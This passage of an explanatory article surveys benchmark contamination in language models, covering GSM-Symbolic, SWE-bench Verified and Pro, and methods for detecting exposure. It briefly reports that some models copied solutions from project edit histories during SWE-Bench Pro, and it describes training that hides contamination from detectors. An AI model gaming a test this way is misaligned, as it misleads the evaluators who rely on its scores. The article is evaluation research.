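The spread in scores is the weakest of these arguments. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that scores on sets of 100 questions vary by chance even if a model's ability doesn't change. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)/100). For Phi-3.5-mini, which averaged 82.1%, that is 3.8 points, so chance alone should produce a gap of about 17 points between the highest and lowest scores on 50 such sets. The actual gap was about 15.

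The lower scores with new numbers may partly reflect harder arithmetic. In the Apple paper's example template, the original question has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. By the blog post's estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though the estimate covers only one template.

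Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new versions contain larger numbers overall. They retested 20 of the open models and compared each original question with its own variants, to account for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models' scores changed significantly, and four of those changes were no longer significant once they also accounted for the size of the numbers. For Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic.

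A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except learned patterns for the drops in two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, which were 8 and 6 points in the Apple results. It is fair to conclude that some small models from 2024 depended on the published wording or numbers, but the study does not support a claim about language models in general. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions.

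None of this explains why accuracy collapses when irrelevant clauses are added, since the drop is far too large to be chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested another explanation, that many of the clauses are ambiguous. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 similar clauses for the post. With all 945, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as the original paper had reported. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. On those questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

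One clause that passed was that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later month. One that failed was that three of Qasim's baskets had turned out to be two-pointers. That could well change his total, so adjusting it is a sensible reading of the question.

GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because the post used the version that was current when Apple published its paper, so its recovery cannot come from progress since 2024. But the filter may be unreliable. Another model applying the same criteria kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and a model may label a clause ambiguous because models tend to misread it. The clause about small kiwis seems clear enough to most people, but two models got it wrong.

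GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic are now mainly of historical interest. By June 2024 the top models had passed 95% on GSM8K, and Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 because it expected school mathematics to be too easy by then to tell new models apart. In the 2026 rerun, current models reliably solved elementary word problems, including those with a distracting clause if the clause was clearly irrelevant.

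### Changed answers, reworded questions and generated problems

Researchers have since applied the same idea to broader tests. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, kept the questions but replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model that had memorised the link between a question and its answer could no longer rely on that link. Across 16 models, accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%, and several large models did worse than chance. Accuracy fell much less for models trained specifically for reasoning. *None of the Others* (2025), which presents the technique, lists models such as o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since succeeded by newer models.

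The change also makes the questions harder, because a model now has to reject every other option instead of only recognising the right answer. If it can reject each of three wrong options with probability 0.9, independently, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. Models may also be biased against choosing "none". A model's score could therefore drop a lot even if it had not memorised any items.

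A private test helps to separate these effects. Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a public set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on a private set of university entrance questions. Before the change, models did slightly better on the private set, so exposure cannot have been the main source of their scores. After the change, accuracy fell more on MMLU than on the private set. The extra difficulty of rejecting options should lower scores on both sets, so only the additional fall on MMLU is evidence of memorisation, and other differences between the two exams could also explain it.

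Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, changed the wording instead. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways, once as a paraphrase and once as an indirect version that described the key people or things without naming them. They call the six models they tested frontier models, though none was among the leaders by late 2026.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect version |
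|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

The average drop from the original to the indirect version was 7.0 points. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute it to reliance on familiar wording, but an indirect description also adds a step, because the model first has to work out what the question is about. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, which may have favoured it. Its score did not drop, while every other model's did, except for DeepSeek-R1's gain on the paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1's score on the original questions was close to the 25% expected from guessing, which for a strong reasoning model suggests a fault in how the researchers collected its answers.

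They also searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them online with the answer. The sciences had the highest rate of exposure, but mathematics dropped by only 5.1 points, while law and ethics each dropped by 19.8. This does not fit their claim that the most exposed subjects showed the largest drops. The large falls for Qwen and Llama still deserve an explanation, and the paraphrases are the better evidence because they should not add a step to the questions. A larger set of questions would be more convincing, with people checking that each new version keeps the original's meaning and difficulty.

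Generating problems by computer avoids much of this work. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that generate problems for 44 kinds of task, from basic arithmetic to puzzles for which no fast general method is known. Each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. Even if a model had trained on a billion problems from one task, a new problem would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. The programs also work out the correct answer, and either confirm that it is the only one or list the others. *BeyondBench* leaves out any problem whose shortest solution is too long for the model's output limit, so that models don't fail for lack of space.

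On the hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.2%, Qwen2.5-72B 33.4% and Llama 3.3 70B 27.2%. GPT-5's overall accuracy was 16.8% lower without tools such as code execution. These scores cannot come from stored answers, but they do not measure how much memorisation inflates scores on other benchmarks, because there is no public version of the same test for comparison. A low score on a very hard problem is also weak evidence about whether a model has learned to solve easier ones.

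### Practising the task without seeing the test

A model can't answer new questions by recalling them, but it may have practised on similar ones. A developer who knows that buyers will look at GSM8K scores can train a model on thousands of similar word problems without including any from the test. The model will then do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, and a search for leaked questions will find nothing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task", and according to the title of their paper, it "confounds evaluation and emergence".

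Practice is not cheating, and people prepare for exams in the same way. Whether it matters depends on what someone concludes from the score. If the claim is only that a model can solve school word problems, practice doesn't undermine it. But practice can distort a comparison between two models. Suppose model A gets 60% and model B gets 70%, but only B has practised such problems. If both would get 75% after the same practice, the gap reflects their preparation, not their general ability. A comparison of general ability should therefore give every model the same practice before the test.

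The same confusion can affect claims about emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability in larger or newer models. An older model may fail a multiple-choice exam because it was trained on few examples of the format. If a newer model was trained on many, its higher score looks like a new ability.

Training can also teach a model a narrow skill. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 generated word problems with one extra clause. It improved slightly on problems with one extra clause from templates it had not seen, but got worse on problems with two. Testing it only on new problems with one extra clause would have shown just the improvement.

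### Private tests reach their limits too

New benchmarks now "get created and solved with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). If leaked questions were the main reason they are solved so quickly, tests with secret questions should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues looked for this difference in 60 language-model benchmarks (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026). They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. By their measure, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, and private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones.

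This is weak evidence against the view that leaks explain most high scores, because only four of the benchmarks were private. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so even if none of those four had been, the chance of that happening by luck would have been roughly one in 16. The study also compared how saturated the benchmarks were at one point in time, not how quickly they became saturated.

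The measure itself depends heavily on one choice. It compares the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ with the uncertainty of that gap:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n items. For example, if the best model gets 95% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth-best gets 92%, the standard error is 6.2 points and the saturation is 0.79, which counts as high. With all 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.1 points and the saturation is below 0.001. When they switched from √n to n, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% kept the same saturation category.

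Saturation, where the leading models' scores bunch together near the top, also differs from inflation. It can happen on a public test because every model has memorised the test, but it can also happen on a secret test because every leading model has mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of items predicted saturation best. They suggest that developers gradually optimise for any fixed test. That would include practising its task, which developers can do even when the test is secret.

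### Problems with no published answer

An unsolved problem is the most extreme kind of new question, because no answer exists for a model to have memorized. A recent example is the problem of finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. For decades, they had not known whether a method without random choices could be as fast.

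Khanna, Putterman and Song answered it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, posted on November 23, 2026. In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the new algorithm, also acknowledges help from two OpenAI models with some of its proofs. Its shortest-path results come with files in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

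Such a result is far stronger evidence of ability than a correct answer on a benchmark, because a model can answer a four-option question correctly by guessing, but nobody finds a correct new algorithm that way. The model had probably read the earlier papers on spanning trees and may have combined their techniques, but the combination was new, and human researchers build on earlier work in the same way.

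The result does not show how often the model would solve other problems of similar difficulty, because people hear much less about failed attempts than about successes. Researchers also chose the question and checked the answer. The result concerns only one model, so it is no evidence about others that score equally well on the same benchmarks.

The rewritten test also doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra answers any particular public test item. Like the small networks that Du and colleagues trained on sums, the model could have the skill and still answer some items from memory.

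## SWE-bench Verified: bug fixes recalled from memory

Many programming benchmarks reuse problems with public solutions, so a model may already know the solution. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was the usual measure of how well models repair software for a year and a half. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on February 23 that many of the hardest tasks had faulty tests and that leading models could reproduce some of the original bug fixes. OpenAI, which released the benchmark in August 2024, has stopped reporting scores on it.

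### Real bugs and hidden tests

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task begins with an issue, a user's report of a bug or request for a change. A model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve it.

The change must then pass every one of a set of tests that the model never sees. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, while others check that nothing else has broken. Some tests in the first version rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

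A model doesn't have to reproduce the original fix, because the tests should accept any code that works. But the fix is public, along with the discussion around it, the release notes announcing it and the later versions of the project that contain it.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

In the six months before the audit, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know why models still failed the remaining tasks. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of these tasks (59.4%).

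In 49 tasks, the tests require a detail that the issue does not mention. For example, the tests in one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the issue does not describe. One of these is based on a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that resolved three issues. The task describes only one of them but tests all three. The remaining seven tasks have various other faults.

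The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because o3 often failed them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best model at the time. Progress had probably slowed partly because few fair tasks were left to solve.

### What three models recalled

To look for exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, original fix and tests. It got 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply, for example by supplying the first words of the model's next answer. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI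 reviewed the strong examples by hand before publishing a few.

The most convincing published example comes from Gemini, which was given only the ID `django__django-11099`. The ID doesn't indicate what the bug is or how to fix it, but Gemini described a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that let usernames end in a line break. It then produced the fix, a change to the ending of two search patterns, with the right file and line numbers.

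Claude got an ID and a short description of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the method, and quoted a comment and the code below it word for word. The fix deleted those lines, so Claude had recalled the code from before the fix, which a model attempting the task can read anyway.

GPT-5.2 received an ID and most of an issue's title, a request that a login function not query the database when the username is missing. It replied with the condition that the original fix added, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the username elsewhere. GPT-5.2 could also have worked out most of the answer from the title. Only the password check suggests that it remembered the fix, and a careful programmer might have added that check too.

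### How a faulty test favours memory

OpenAI had first suspected exposure when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. A programmer could solve the problem with a parameter of another name and still fail the tests. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django 4.1 introduced the parameter, but the model was working on code from before the change. It had apparently learned the name from release notes or later code, possibly without training on a copy of the benchmark.

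Faulty tests and exposure are separate problems that push scores in opposite directions. A faulty test lowers the score of a capable model that has never seen the fix, while exposure can raise the score of a model that has. When both are present, the test favours a model that remembers what the original programmer did over one that is better at programming.

For the same reason, a pass on a faulty test is better evidence of memory than a pass on a sound one. Suppose that a capable model with no memory of the pylint fix would choose the name `get_annotation` 2% of the time, and a model that remembers the fix would choose it 90% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model remembers the fix by 0.9/0.02 = 45. If the tests accepted any working fix, both models might pass 90% of the time, and a pass would leave the odds unchanged. That factor of 45 depends on how hard the name is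 to guess, and OpenAI accepts that some models might arrive at it by intuition.

A model that recalls a fix must have seen it, but this doesn't prove that the model recalled other fixes or relied on memory when it solved the task. The 31 near-impossible tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, so even if GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, they would account for 6.2 points of its score. Memory may also have helped on tasks with sound tests, but passing those tests doesn't show whether it did.

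OpenAI states that models exposed to a task are more likely to solve it, but gives no figures. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI also did not release its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check the claim. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect real improvement in software development therefore goes further than its published evidence. The evidence does support retiring the benchmark, since nobody can tell how much of a two-point gain comes from skill.

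### Naming the faulty file from the bug report

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), researchers at Purdue University and Microsoft, had found signs of exposure the year before. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, they gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed fixing. They compared results on the 500 Verified tasks with results on three other sets: a set of other SWE-bench tasks, a set of mostly newer issues from the same projects, and a set of issues from seven other popular Python projects. The table gives the share of correct answers for the two best-performing models.

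| Source of the issues | Number | o3 | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 73% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 71% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 56% |
| Other popular projects | 245 | 55% | 56% |

The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest result for the other projects, slightly below the values in its chart. Some issues mention a file path, which makes the question easy. When Liang and colleagues left out issues with paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the other projects.

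They infer that models memorised both individual tasks and the 12 projects, but their results support the first claim much better than the second. If models knew the benchmark's projects unusually well, they should also do better on new issues from those projects than on issues from other projects, but six of the ten models did not. The models' advantage is mostly on the older, published tasks.

Even that advantage could have other explanations. Reviewers had removed vague issues from the Verified set, which should make the right file easier to guess. A project's files may also have moved since a model was trained. And a correct guess can come from ordinary knowledge, since someone who knows Django well can often tell which file handles usernames.

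The results of another of their experiments are harder to explain without memory. They deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that matched the official solution (tokens are words or fragments of words). For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. In a third test, models saw only the lines before a fix and had to continue from there. Depending on the model, they reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks. This test did not include other projects for comparison, and a short passage may be easy to guess.

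### Disguising the code

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much familiarity with a project helps a model. They disguised the projects without changing what the code does. Their system reworded the issue, replaced the project's own names throughout, reordered functions within files and rewrote the code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The system translated the model's commands back into the original names, so the same hidden tests could grade the result.

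| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini was tested on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure, so its 14.4-point drop probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. In the other three models, changing the names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, which was most of the total drop. Rewording the issue lowered the score of one of these models by 2.0 points and did not affect the other two.

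These drops reflect more than the loss of memorised fixes. The disguise also keeps a model from using general knowledge of Django, which a human expert would be right to use, and it replaces a descriptive name with an uninformative one. On one Django task, a model took 217 steps with the disguise instead of 37, but ended with the same fix.

To check whether the disguise makes tasks harder in general, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is only slightly reassuring, because a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The models tested on the full benchmark therefore kept most of their scores under the disguise, and familiarity of some kind was worth roughly 6 to 11 points to them.

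### SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, developed by Scale AI, as a replacement. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This also supports the February results for Verified, because if GPT-5 had merely been leaking the answers, it should have leaked them for both benchmarks.

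The recommendation lasted less than five months. On July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken. Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that required details the task didn't state. Other tests were so thin that incomplete fixes passed.

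By then the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model had passed about 587 tasks, but even the lower count of broken tasks left only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks. Thin tests can explain some of these passes, but the agents' review found thin tests in only 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. Lucky guesses, recall or reviewers' mistakes must explain at least 26 others.

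Models could also find an answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. Ganhotra cites footnotes in the launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 where the developers acknowledge signs of memorisation in coding benchmarks they report scores on.

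### Detecting exposure when the training data are secret

Questioning a model, as OpenAI did, finds only what the model can be prompted to repeat. Statistical tests are designed to detect weaker traces of memorization. The simplest are likelihood tests, like the one used on GSM8K, which measure the probability a model assigns to the benchmark's text. But a model also assigns high probability to predictable text it has never seen. Some variants correct for this by using only the least probable words, or by comparing the result with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

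Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure a change in probability instead. Their method, CoDeC, first records the average log-probability of an item x on its own. It then puts another item from the same dataset in front of x and measures again:

Δ(x) = log-probability with the extra item − log-probability without it.

An example of the same kind usually helps a model that has not trained on the dataset, because it shows the format and style. A model that has trained on the dataset gains little, and the extra text can disrupt what it has memorised. The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions for which Δ is negative, meaning that the added example makes the question less probable. If this happens for 850 of 1,000 questions, the score is 85%, above the 80% that the researchers treat as a warning.

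On models with known training data, CoDeC distinguished datasets the models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 to 0.896 for three likelihood tests. But it detects familiarity with a kind of text rather than with particular items. After Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on part of MMLU, a set of exam questions, the score was also high for MMLU questions the model had not seen. They accept that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. CoDeC also needs the probabilities a model assigns to each token, so it mainly suits open models.

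Methods that depend on exact text fail when the questions are reworded. In *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a likelihood test gave Qwen2.5-Math a score of 0.730 on MATH, a set of competition problems the model had trained on, but only 0.191 after GPT-4o reworded the problems. Tests that ask a model to complete a truncated question also failed on the reworded problems.

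Their alternative, the Zero-CoT Probe, makes a model answer at once, without writing out its reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT). One problem has a 12-inch stack of six books, with 80 pages to the inch, and asks for the average number of pages per book. The answer is 12 × 80 / 6 = 160. A matching problem has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. A model that has stored the first answer can give it immediately, but that answer doesn't help with the second problem.

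Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math solved 49.3% of the MATH problems it had trained on, 43.1% of reworded versions with the same numbers and 31.3% of versions with new numbers. New numbers can make mental arithmetic harder, but they hardly did on GSM1k, which appeared after the model's training. The model solved 23.3% of the original GSM1k problems and 22.2% of the altered copies.

Lan and colleagues convert the gap into a "contamination confidence". If p is the probability of a gap at least this large without exposure, they calculate

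B = 1/(−e · p · ln p) and C = B/(B + 1), for p below 1/e.

For p = 0.01, B is 8.0 and C is 0.89. The name is misleading because the real probability of exposure could be much lower than C. B is the strongest evidence for exposure that such a p-value could provide, and C also assumes even odds of exposure beforehand.

### Training that hides the traces

A model can keep much of the benefit of having seen benchmark questions even after the signs of that exposure are gone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Its average score was 8.8 points higher than after the same kind of training without those questions. At this stage, some of the ten detection methods they tried could identify which questions it had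 seen. A simple likelihood test had an AUC of 0.755, and the best method, which compares the model with a reference model, reached 0.891.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers, using only problems from outside the benchmarks. The likelihood test fell to 0.613, and after 156 steps it was close to chance. The model had not simply forgotten. It still scored 5.0 points more than a model that had the same reinforcement learning but had never seen the questions. (Wang and colleagues report 7.1 points, but they compare it with a model that had no reinforcement learning.)

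They trace the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change the model. With clipping, the probabilities of seen and unseen questions moved closer together. Without it, the likelihood test lost 2.2 points of AUC, on a scale of 100, instead of 14.2.

Contamination can escape detection even without reinforcement learning. After models that could already reason had a final round of training on benchmark questions with worked reasoning, one model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but almost all the detectors did little better than chance. The training had also made the models more confident on similar questions they had not seen, which removed the difference in confidence that the detectors look for. A clean result from these tests is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model has not seen a benchmark.

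The Zero-CoT Probe held up better. Lan and colleagues trained two models on reworded benchmark questions and then applied reinforcement learning, and the probe could still distinguish the questions the models had been exposed to from the others. But the probe needs problems whose numbers can be changed without changing the method, and commercial models may reason even when told not to. It has no obvious equivalent for bug reports, where the answer is a change to an existing codebase of thousands of lines.

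## Test items put into training on purpose

Even a perfect test for exposure would not show how many points exposure had added to a score, because a model that saw a bug fix during training might have been able to write it anyway. Interpreting the score requires knowing whether the model would have answered correctly without having seen the item.

The most direct way to measure the effect of training on a test item is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included it. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls this causal contamination analysis and explains that it was rare because training a language model from scratch is expensive. For the same reason, an extensive early study used models with only 124 million parameters. Training an existing model further on test items is cheaper, but provides weaker evidence about leaks scattered through the original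 training data.

### Why comparing seen and unseen items is not enough

Suppose a search of the training data shows that a model saw some of a benchmark's items, and the model gets 80% of those right and 60% of the others. The 20-point gap may overstate the effect of exposure, because the items that spread across the web may be easier or better known, and the web may contain more related material about them. If the model would have got 75% of the seen items right without seeing them, exposure added only 5 points.

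Write Y₁ for accuracy with exposure and Y₀ for accuracy without it. Then

Y₁(seen) − Y₀(unseen) = [Y₁(seen) − Y₀(seen)] + [Y₀(seen) − Y₀(unseen)].

The left bracket is the effect of exposure, and the right bracket is the difference between the two groups of items. Nobody can observe Y₀(seen) in a finished model, so nobody can separate the two. But if an experimenter randomly chooses which items go into the training data, the right bracket is zero on average.

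### Two adapters, each trained on half the answers

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured both outcomes for the same items. Singh built 2,048 small programming tasks, half of them SQL database queries and half short Python functions. Each program has one missing value, such as the threshold in a filter. The task shows four candidate values and a meaningless key, and a private registry determines which value belongs to that key. The task gives no hint of the answer, so a model that has not seen the registry can only guess, with a one-in-four chance of being right.

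A fixed program inserts the value the model chose into the code and runs the code on hidden data. Singh tried all four candidate values beforehand and kept a task only if one passed every check and each of the others failed at least a quarter of the checks.

He then trained two adapters for each model and language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Adapter A learned the answers to a random half of the tasks and adapter B learned the answers to the other half. Both also trained on the same unrelated material. For every task there is therefore one adapter that saw the answer and one that did not. If E is the adapter that saw the answer to task f and E′ is the other, the effect over n tasks is

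τ = (1/n) Σ [accuracy of E on f − accuracy of E′ on f].

Each adapter tried each task 16 times. If the exposed adapter is right 6 times and the other adapter is right 4 times, that task contributes 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points, to the average. The task's difficulty cancels out because both adapters are tested on the same task.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain | Gain when reworded | Gain with names changed |
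|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve gains are in percentage points, and all of their 95% intervals exclude zero. The gains are modest considering that each adapter was trained on each of its answers 64 times, in two formats. If a model either recalls the answer or guesses evenly among the options, a gain of 3.2 points means it recalled about 4% of the answers, and a gain of 10.7 points means about 14%. The size of the gains also depends on settings that Singh fixed before the main experiment, such as how strongly the adapters acted on the model.

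The model can still recall the value after rewording because all three versions of a task contain the same key, which is all it needs. An ordinary benchmark question has no such label that stays the same when the question is paraphrased. The result therefore shows that a model can recall a stored answer after a change of wording if something recognisable remains, but not that rewording generally fails to expose memorisation.

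Subtracting 3 to 11 points from a public benchmark score would not correct it. Singh made the answers impossible to work out, so the model could only get them by recall. On an ordinary test, recall helps only with questions the model would otherwise get wrong. A model that can solve 90% of the questions and remembers a random 14% of the answers gains only 1.4 points from remembering them. Singh also notes that the experiment measures concentrated training after pretraining, not a typical leak from the web, and that he trained only one adapter per half, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

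### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, varied how many copies of the MATH test set they mixed into the training text, from 0 to 3,162. They trained dozens of small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. The test set has 5,000 problems with written solutions, and the models had to write out a solution rather than choose an option.

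With up to about ten copies of the test in the training data, scores stayed near those of models trained without it. They jumped to the maximum at around a hundred copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's roughly 6.9 billion training tokens.

The models had learned the text but no mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the same as for the uncontaminated models. These models were too small to solve competition problems, so they had no existing skill that training on the leaked solutions could improve. The gains that Spiesberger and colleagues measured on unseen items suggest that larger models may differ.

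Exposure left a trace well before it changed any scores. The researchers also measured the loss on the official solutions, which is lower when a model gives the text a higher probability. They fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the amount of computation, R is the number of copies and E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. With a single copy, almost all the models already had a lower loss than the curve predicts for an unlimited amount of clean training. The comparison with infinite computation extrapolates a long way from very small models, but the gap between loss and score is informative. A likelihood test could flag a model whose benchmark score had not risen at all.

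A memorised solution is also fragile, because the model has to reproduce it token by token. If it recalls each token with probability 0.99, it completes a 15-token solution 86% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, increases the risk of an error at each token. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, scores fell by a factor of about two in models trained on up to ten copies and by a factor of up to 40 in models trained on a thousand. They call high temperature a "truth serum", but it has not been shown to work on a model that can solve some problems and has memorised others. A skilled model also makes more mistakes at high temperature.

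### Exposure that fades

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found evidence for the opposite in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and removed near-duplicates. They then kept 10,000 questions out of training and inserted each of the others into the training data between 4 and 144 times. Since the groups had the same mix of benchmarks, the difference in accuracy between them is a fair estimate of the effect of seeing the questions in training.

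The effect of adding test items to the training data depended on how much other text the model was trained on. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, repeating the test items even a few times had a large effect, which was usually larger in bigger models.

| Parameters | Never inserted | 4 times | 12 times | 144 times |
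|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22% | 48.14% | 56.92% | 96.45% |
| 350 million | 44.72% | 55.69% | 69.90% | 95.50% |
| 774 million | 49.16% | 64.76% | 81.30% | 96.05% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06% | 67.61% | 82.32% | 95.40% |

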